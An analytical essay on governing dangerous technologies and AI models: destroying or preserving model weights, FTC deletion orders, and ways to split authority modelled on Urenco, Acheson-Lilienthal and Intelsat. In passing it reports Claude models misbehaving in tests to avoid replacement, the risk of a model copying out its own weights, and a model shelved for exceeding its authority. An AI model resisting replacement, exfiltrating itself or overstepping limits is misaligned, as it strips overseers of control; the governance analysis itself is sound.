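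The horsepox experiment, in which scientists built a relative of the smallpox virus from ordered DNA, weakened the arguments both for destroying the remaining smallpox stocks and for keeping them. Scientists have published the genetic sequence of smallpox and could probably rebuild it the same way. Destroying the stocks would therefore give less protection than people once hoped, and there is less reason to keep them because a laboratory that later needed the virus might be able to make it again.

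WHO teams inspect the two laboratories that keep stocks of the smallpox virus for safety. Even if both laboratories destroyed their stocks in front of witnesses, nobody could be certain that the virus was gone. In 2014, American government scientists clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and some of the virus was still alive.

The delays are partly a result of the rule that the virus stays until there is agreement on a date to destroy it. That is a reasonable default for the first few years, because nobody can undo destruction, but "temporary" retention has now lasted more than three decades past the first deadline. Under a better rule, permission to keep something dangerous would expire unless its holder could name research that still needs it.

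### Orders to delete a model

Governments have already ordered companies to destroy AI models, though for reasons other than dual-use risk. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can require a company to delete models built with data that the company obtained unlawfully. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it gained by breaking the law.

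The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, when it told Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete any that came "in whole or in part" from Facebook users' data (Mintz, 2024). In 2021 it gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, 90 days to delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures. According to a statement quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, such orders are meant to stop companies from profiting by breaking the law, because the commission had previously let offenders keep technology that owed much of its value to improperly obtained data. CyberScoop counts five such cases up to the FTC's settlements with Amazon over its Ring cameras and Alexa voice assistant.

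In the Everalbum case, the FTC required the company to delete the models and mostly relied on it to check that they were gone. Everalbum had to send the commission a sworn statement confirming the deletion. The threat of prosecution deters lying, but a company can't report a backup it has forgotten.

Deletion would be a much harsher remedy for a frontier model. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, and under the wording of the early orders, even a small unlawful part could require deleting the whole model. The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador called it one of "the more extreme measures" and said a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. In December 2025 the FTC also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the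 order burdened innovation too much (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*).

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, describes how other authorities and litigants now ask for the destruction of models in cases beyond those involving unlawfully collected data. American courts can order the destruction of copies that infringe copyright, and The New York Times asked for such an order in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. European data protection authorities can order a company to erase data, and in 2024 their joint board said such an order could cover a whole model.

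No US or EU law known to be in force clearly lets a government order a frontier model destroyed because of what it can do. The US export controls of June 2026 cut off access to two models but did not require Anthropic to delete them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission seek a model's withdrawal or recall, but the developer would keep the weights. European product law lets authorities have a dangerous product destroyed. That power might apply to a robot and its controller, but nobody has tested whether it applies to the model behind a hosted service.

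A state can therefore act against a model much more easily for how its developer made it than for the danger it poses. Most of these powers would not apply to a model that could disable a country's power grid if the developer had licensed all its training data. The ministry in the robot case would need to write a right of destruction into its contract.

### Whether to destroy a dangerous model or keep it

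Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models that its staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI laboratories. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process under these commitments.

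Anthropic gives four reasons to reduce the harm of retiring a model. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. In tests that used fictional scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object, so promising to preserve a model might make it less likely to resist. The most speculative reason is that a model might have interests of its own.

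Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, finds most of these reasons respectable but rejects the one about resistance. He argues that if people adopt a policy because they are afraid of annoying an AI, they should never have deployed that AI. That is a good objection to deploying such a model, but once it has been deployed, storing its weights is a cheap precaution, and deleting them wouldn't undo the deployment.

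Haggstrom's main objection is that a model might turn out after release to be extremely dangerous, for example because it can help someone build a biological weapon. A thief might steal the stored weights, or the model or another AI might copy them out. Anthropic's published promise to keep model weights makes no exception for this case. Haggstrom thinks the company should then break its promise, and so should not have made it.

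The risk of theft also accumulates the longer a model is stored. If the chance of theft is 2% each year, the chance of a theft within 20 years is about 33%. But the damage from a theft usually declines as other developers catch up, because thieves gain little from a model that is worse than a free one. Smallpox, by contrast, grows more dangerous as fewer people have immunity. The case for deleting a model is therefore strongest while it is far ahead of all publicly available models.

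The engineers of a surveillance model may trust the ministers who ordered it but fear those in a later government. A promise to keep the weights for the company's lifetime would preserve them for any later owner, including a state that nationalises the company. Deleting the weights keeps the model from a new government only if that government can't quickly rebuild it using the staff and the training records.

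There are good reasons to keep even a dangerous model for a while. Defenders may need it to learn what a thief with a copy could do. If OpenAI had deleted the research model behind the July attack on Hugging Face as soon as it discovered the attack, nobody could have run the model again to investigate its behaviour. A developer could also delete a model to hide its mistakes, so it shouldn't be free to delete one involved in a serious incident until outside investigators have finished examining it.

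The model's possible interests are harder to weigh. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, considers Anthropic's promise a good precedent but doubts that it directly benefits the models. A stored model isn't running, so it is unclear what it would gain. Preservation would let people run the model later if they come to think they owe it something. That possibility is worth the small cost of storing an ordinary model, but it is too uncertain to justify keeping one that could help kill thousands of people.

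OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority. This kept the model from customers but didn't require anyone to delete it. Developers usually start with a base model trained on a large body of data, then train it further to follow instructions. If the fault came from the later training, OpenAI could keep the base model and repeat only that stage, without paying to train the base again. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, so the two models may share a base, although the company could have already been preparing another one. If OpenAI did reuse the base, it needs to test the new model for the old fault.

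A reader commenting on Haggstrom's essay suggests a compromise for the most dangerous models. The developer would keep one copy on a machine with no network connection, let safety researchers study it there, and set a date for its permanent deletion. The robot company could do this with a dangerous version of its controller. It would erase that version from every robot and split the key to the last copy between the ministry and an outside laboratory, so neither could open it alone. The company should set the deletion date before it locks the copy away, and anyone who wants an extension should have to show what research remains.

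## Dividing the decisions in a project with public and private owners

Splitting the key to a dangerous controller is one way to stop an owner from deciding alone. Governments and companies have several other ways, most of them older than AI.

### Six ways to split authority

A state can gain expertise and keep most of the control by owning a facility and hiring a private operator to run it. The US government, for example, owns the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and a company formed by two universities and a research organisation runs it under contract. The government sets the work, inspects it and can replace the operator. The operator can go to court over money, but it can't decide what happens to a weapon.

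A *golden share* is a small stake, sometimes a single share, with a veto over a list of decisions. Britain holds one in BAE Systems and one in Rolls-Royce, mainly to keep foreigners from taking control. The United States took one in US Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. The veto covers only the listed decisions, and it doesn't let the state start anything or inspect a laboratory.

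A foreign-owned company that does classified work in the United States may have to appoint American citizens with security clearances, approved by the Defense Department, to its board. These directors oversee the classified work, while the foreign owner receives the profits but can't see the work itself. Under the strictest version, the owner also hands over its voting rights and keeps a say in only a few matters, such as selling the company or filing for bankruptcy.

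*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the American rule for nuclear weapons, under which two officers must turn two keys at the same moment, with the keys too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule stops a rogue officer from acting alone, but it does little against a bad order if both officers answer to the commander who gave it.

An outside supervisor can have the power to stop an activity. A bank supervisor, for example, can freeze a product or block a dividend, whereas an auditor can only report. But having the power isn't enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

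*International ownership.* Several governments, or companies they choose, own the project together, and each government can block certain decisions.

| Device | Who can start | Who can veto | Who can inspect | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned, privately run | The state | The state | The state | The operator, over its contract |
| Golden share | The company | The state, on listed matters | Nobody, unless the terms add it | The company, in court |
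| Security board | The company | The cleared directors, on security | The board and the defence department | The company, to the department |
| Two keys | Both holders together | Either holder | Nobody, unless the rules add it | Nobody, unless the rules add it |
| Outside supervisor | The company | The supervisor, on listed actions | The supervisor | The company, to a court or panel |
| International ownership | The joint company | Each government | Governments and international inspectors | A government, to arbitration |

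A mixed project will probably need more than one of these, because none of them covers starting, stopping, inspecting and appealing equally well.

### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Urenco enriches uranium for power stations. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of the metal that splits most easily. Enriching the uranium much further produces material for a bomb, so a company that can make the fuel could also make bomb material.

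Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop the centrifuge together and sell enrichment. Each government could take an equal share in the business or nominate a company to take it. For many years the British and Dutch states have each owned a third, and two German energy companies have shared the rest.

The managers run the business, and a Joint Committee of the three governments controls the technology. The treaty text, published as the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each government one vote and requires unanimous decisions. The committee decides on any proposal to send information or equipment outside the three countries or to license the process there. It also approves who owns the joint companies and where they build major plants. The companies must obey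 its directives.

The governments bound themselves as well as the companies. None of them may exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must offer it to the joint company first, and may go ahead alone only if the company hasn't accepted within four months. All three governments promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons, including Germany and the Netherlands, to get them, and not to let the joint companies make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

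If the governments disagree about what the treaty means, they first take the dispute to the committee and then talk directly. After that, any government involved can demand arbitration, unless another government objects on security grounds. This exception is a weakness because the most serious disputes are likely to concern security. The rules on leaving are better. After ten years any government may withdraw on a year's notice, but the duties on secrecy, peaceful use and inspection remain in force until the parties agree how to continue them.

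The system has worked well when somebody asked for a transfer. In 1992 the three governments made an agreement with the United States on building an enrichment plant there, and a later treaty text from the UK Government confirms that it covers Urenco's plant in New Mexico. They made another agreement before the French company Areva could use the centrifuges, and Tractatenblad (2005), the Dutch treaty series, records that this too was for purposes other than weapons material. Urenco (2017) says its American plant enriches uranium for civil power. US officials have generally treated that uranium as unavailable for making tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, so the agreement seems to have limited even a very powerful customer.

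### How A. Q. Khan got the designs

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, saw centrifuge technology without asking the Joint Committee. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. He had no clearance to go there, but his employers let him, and he went back many times. In September 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges and left him alone with them for 16 days.

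FDO moved A.Q. Khan off enrichment work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan that December with copied designs and the names of nearly 100 suppliers, and Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978. From the late 1980s his network supplied centrifuge parts to Iran, then to Libya and probably to North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, an official Dutch inquiry could not prove that he had deliberately taken secrets, but found it plausible that Pakistan got them through him.

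Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, had tried to warn people. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) accepts that in 1975 he twice phoned FDO's parent company anonymously about a foreign colleague, but could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager, but only in general terms, because he knew the manager and Khan got on well. He gave a full account in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left. In 1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph secret material. By Veerman's account, a director said it would be better to burn it. FDO dismissed him in 1978, and in 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that his warnings were the reason. The ministry found no evidence that the state had taken part.

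The security services may have had a better chance than Veerman to stop Khan. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him (Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). Laufer reports that American officials twice talked the Dutch out of arresting Khan, but dates this to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan already had the designs. The ministry quotes the writer of a Dutch book on the case, who doubts that listening to Veerman would have stopped Khan but thinks better intelligence work might have.

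Unanimous consent therefore protects well against a government that wants to sell the technology, but it doesn't stop an employee from copying it into a notebook. The partners already had a rule on clearances, and Khan's employers ignored it. Besides drawings, Khan took a list of suppliers, which Pakistan could use to find parts. Anyone adopting this arrangement should extend inspections to subcontractors and give people like Veerman a contact outside their employer.

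### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In 1946 an American committee proposed much stronger international control than the Joint Committee would have. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led its technical advisers. The advisers included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos.

The advisers doubted that inspection alone could work. If every country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to detect when a legal plant started to serve a secret bomb programme, and countries would still race to build plants. The advisers wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would then not have to guess its purpose,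 because any such plant would break the rules.

The authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a government seized the plants on its own soil, other countries would still have theirs, and would have perhaps a year's warning before the first bombs.

Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Negotiations stalled. The plan's technical design could not solve the problem that each side was asked to give up its protection before it could see whether the other would.

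The plan still influences AI policy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names the authority as a possible template for an international partnership that would buy or fund AI from private developers and widen access to it. AI would be harder to control than uranium. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one doing harmless work, and a government that seizes a copy of the weights does not need to build another plant.

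### One AI project, or several?

Recent proposals for joint AI projects differ mainly in who would hold the vetoes.

A national project would give one government all the decisions about how a capability is used, disclosed, released or dismantled. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to develop advanced AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies as more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by one state or by big technology firms.

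CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a more open model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a CERN for AI would have fewer legitimacy problems if its members were accountable democracies from every region, and that securing one large developer might cost less than securing many. CERN is easy to trust partly because its founding convention requires it to publish its results and keep out of military work, but a laboratory that trained dangerous models couldn't publish everything.

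Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) instead takes Intelsat as its model. The United States and its allies founded the organisation in 1964, and it built the first global network of communications satellites, covering every continent by 1969. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but some important decisions needed another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If the members couldn't agree on matters such as budgets and launches within 60 days, the extra share required fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Americans still needed support from other members, but the Europeans could only delay such a decision, not block it for good.

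Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a way to divide decisions in a project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding countries. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Releasing a model's weights would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block a release alone but would need five other founders to approve one. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the founders' leaders would all have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

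The obvious objection to a single project is that it concentrates power. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a monopoly, with a moratorium on all other development of advanced AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member country. If the only project went wrong, no competitor could offer a safer model or show that the project's claims were false.

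Forethought replies that countries in a coalition would insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others, and that the project would have time to slow down if nobody else was racing it. This is a good argument for choosing a coalition over a purely American project. It is less convincing when the alternative is several well-regulated private companies, and Forethought lists concentration of power among its own main hesitations on that comparison. The checks may also fail when they matter most, because half the data centres would be on American soil and a government that sent in troops could disconnect a foreign ally's switch.

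*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggests keeping AGI development in one or more private ventures that are regulated and widely open to foreign investors. Foreign shareholders would share in the profits but could not veto how the host country's army uses the model, and such vetoes matter more than shared profits for protection against a single bad decision-maker.

### What *Who Can Say No?* requires

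Formal powers are useless if nobody exercises them. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask AI developers, and anyone who funds, regulates or uses their systems, to say publicly who can stop a dangerous decision. An acceptable answer has four parts:

- a named person who owns the decision
- the date when the arrangement took effect
- a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
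- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has

Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome must challenge the decision before it is made. The record should show whether the decision-maker accepted, overruled or ignored the challenge. Otherwise a company can write down an objection afterwards and claim to have listened. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an outside supervisor, paid from a common fund, who could halt very large training runs, releases of highly capable models and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment.

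Developers' internal sign-off would mostly fail this test, since no outsider can stop a release. A company can publish its answers to the test without slowing down or revealing how its models work.

Whether it would prevent accidents is less clear. The paper lists fifty older safeguards, from football referees to factory workers who can stop a production line, but presents them as illustrations, not evidence that the same rules would work for AI. Three of its writers disclose that they develop tools for reviewing such decisions. The paper also concedes that personal blame can make people choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. It proposes judging whether the decider handled the evidence and warnings properly, not how things turned out. That is the right standard, but a minister facing an angry public may not be judged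 by it.

### An allocation for the robot controller

The robot company's two owners have equal shares, so any vote between them could tie, and they need a third party. Suppose they set up a panel of two roboticists, a judge, a security specialist and a representative of people the robots could harm. Both owners fund the panel two years in advance, and neither can dismiss a member. The panel can inspect anything, including subcontractors, and can stop the robots, but it can't order anyone to use them.

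The chief executive signs each decision by name. Before that, an engineer paid from the panel's fund writes the best case against it.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who can veto | Who must be told | Deadline | What happens on deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use for a new purpose | Either owner | The panel or either owner | A committee of parliament, if the use is military | 30 days | The new use doesn't start; existing ones continue |
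| Disclosure | Either owner or any engineer | The ministry, for technical details only | At once, the maker of any product with a dangerous flaw | 14 days | The panel publishes what the robots do and for whom; the training method stays secret |
| Release | The company | The panel or either owner | The export authority | 60 days | No weights leave; a hosted trial may start if the panel and one owner agree |
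| Dismantling | Either owner or the panel | Nobody, for switching off; the panel, for deleting the last copy | Anyone investigating an incident | 24 hours to switch off; 90 days to delete | One sealed copy remains for a year, then the company deletes it unless the panel extends the time |

The defaults depend on how hard each decision is to undo. If the parties can't agree, the weights stay inside the project, but a hosted trial can go ahead if two of the three support it, similar to Intelsat's 60-day rule. If they disagree about deleting the last copy, the project keeps it for a year and then deletes it, rather than postponing the decision indefinitely, as has happened with the smallpox virus.

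A single party can switch the robots off, and it could abuse that power. For example, an investor might stop a hospital supplier's robots to win a dispute about money. A stop should lapse after 14 days unless a second party supports it. Twice a year, the panel should order a stop without warning and publish how long it took and how many robots kept moving.

An owner has ten days to appeal to a judge with security clearance, and any stop stays in force during the appeal. The ministry can't avoid the appeal by citing security, although a government can avoid arbitration that way under the Treaty of Almelo.

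These safeguards take time and money. With a rival about a year behind, a 60-day review uses up about a sixth of the company's lead. Three vetoes will also block some good uses, since any one veto holder can refuse. The owners could reduce both the delays and the number of good uses blocked by approving whole categories in advance, such as hospital furniture, and saving the full procedure for new kinds of use.

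### A wartime request

If the country is invaded, the ministry may want the robots to make artillery shells by the next day, and thirty days would be far too long to wait. The contract should list shell-making in advance as an emergency use that the minister can authorize by signature, after telling the panel and the parliamentary committee. The permission would lapse after 30 days unless the panel renewed it. The ministry would pay the investors at a rate agreed in peacetime, so they couldn't hold out for more. The contract should also name uses that are forbidden even in an emergency, such as using the robots against the country's own citizens.

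The procedure works only if the ministry accepts it. If the panel refuses to renew, the ministry could carry on anyway, and the investors would probably win only compensation. Splitting the key to the stored copy wouldn't help, because working copies would already be running in the ministry's factories. Parliament could also pass a law to take over the company. The panel could still tell the parliamentary committee what was happening, but that would help only if the committee wanted to know.

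A foreign government with a veto would be harder to ignore, as Urenco's partners are. But it might refuse a request when the country's survival depended on it, and thieves could try to recruit its staff too. Most governments would prefer a ministry that can override everyone in a war to an ally that can leave the country defenceless, and that would be a reasonable choice.

### A leak

Suppose a subcontractor's technician copies the weights to sell abroad. No veto in the table applies, because the technician won't propose a release. The company has to prevent the theft by keeping few copies, logging every access and never leaving one person alone with the file. Urenco's Dutch partner left Khan alone with its documents. Any worker who notices something odd should be able to call the panel directly. The panel, not the employer, should decide whether the technician keeps access while it investigates.

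Intelligence officers may want to leave the suspect in place to see who the buyer is. Sometimes that will be worth it, but they shouldn't be able to approve it alone. The judge on the panel should also have to agree, with each approval lasting a few days, and the suspect should get only altered files in the meantime.

Once a working copy is abroad, the allocation has failed, and nothing in it can reverse the failure. The owners can only warn other governments and ask makers of motors and sensors to watch for unusual orders. That might slow a buyer down, but less than it would have slowed Khan, because the controller runs on inexpensive robots, while Khan needed thousands of precisely made parts.

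### A bankruptcy

Finally, suppose the company can't pay its debts. An administrator takes over, with a duty to raise as much money as possible for the creditors, and the weights are the company's most valuable asset. The highest bidder may be a front for a hostile army. A golden share that covered only the sale of shares wouldn't block this sale, because the administrator would be selling the weights themselves. Courts in some countries can also sell a bankrupt company's property free of other people's claims, or set aside a contract term triggered by the bankruptcy. Export law would still apply to a foreign buyer, but not necessarily to a careless domestic one.

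The owners should therefore never let the company own the weights. A separate foundation could hold them and license them to the company, and any new licence would need the panel's approval. If the company failed, its creditors could sell the factories and the brand, but not the weights. Lenders would charge more for a loan without that security, so the investors would pay for this protection every year, even if the company never failed.

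Even so, bankruptcy would damage the allocation. Unpaid engineers would leave, some for other countries, and take their knowledge of how to train the controller with them. The ministry could pay them to stay for a year, but it can't force them to. The ministry would also be the natural buyer of the investors' half, perhaps at a very low price, and would then hold both owners' vetoes. The contract could pass the investors' veto to the panel instead, but then only the panel's five members could stop the ministry from taking sole control of the robots. They would depend on a fund with at most two years' money in it.
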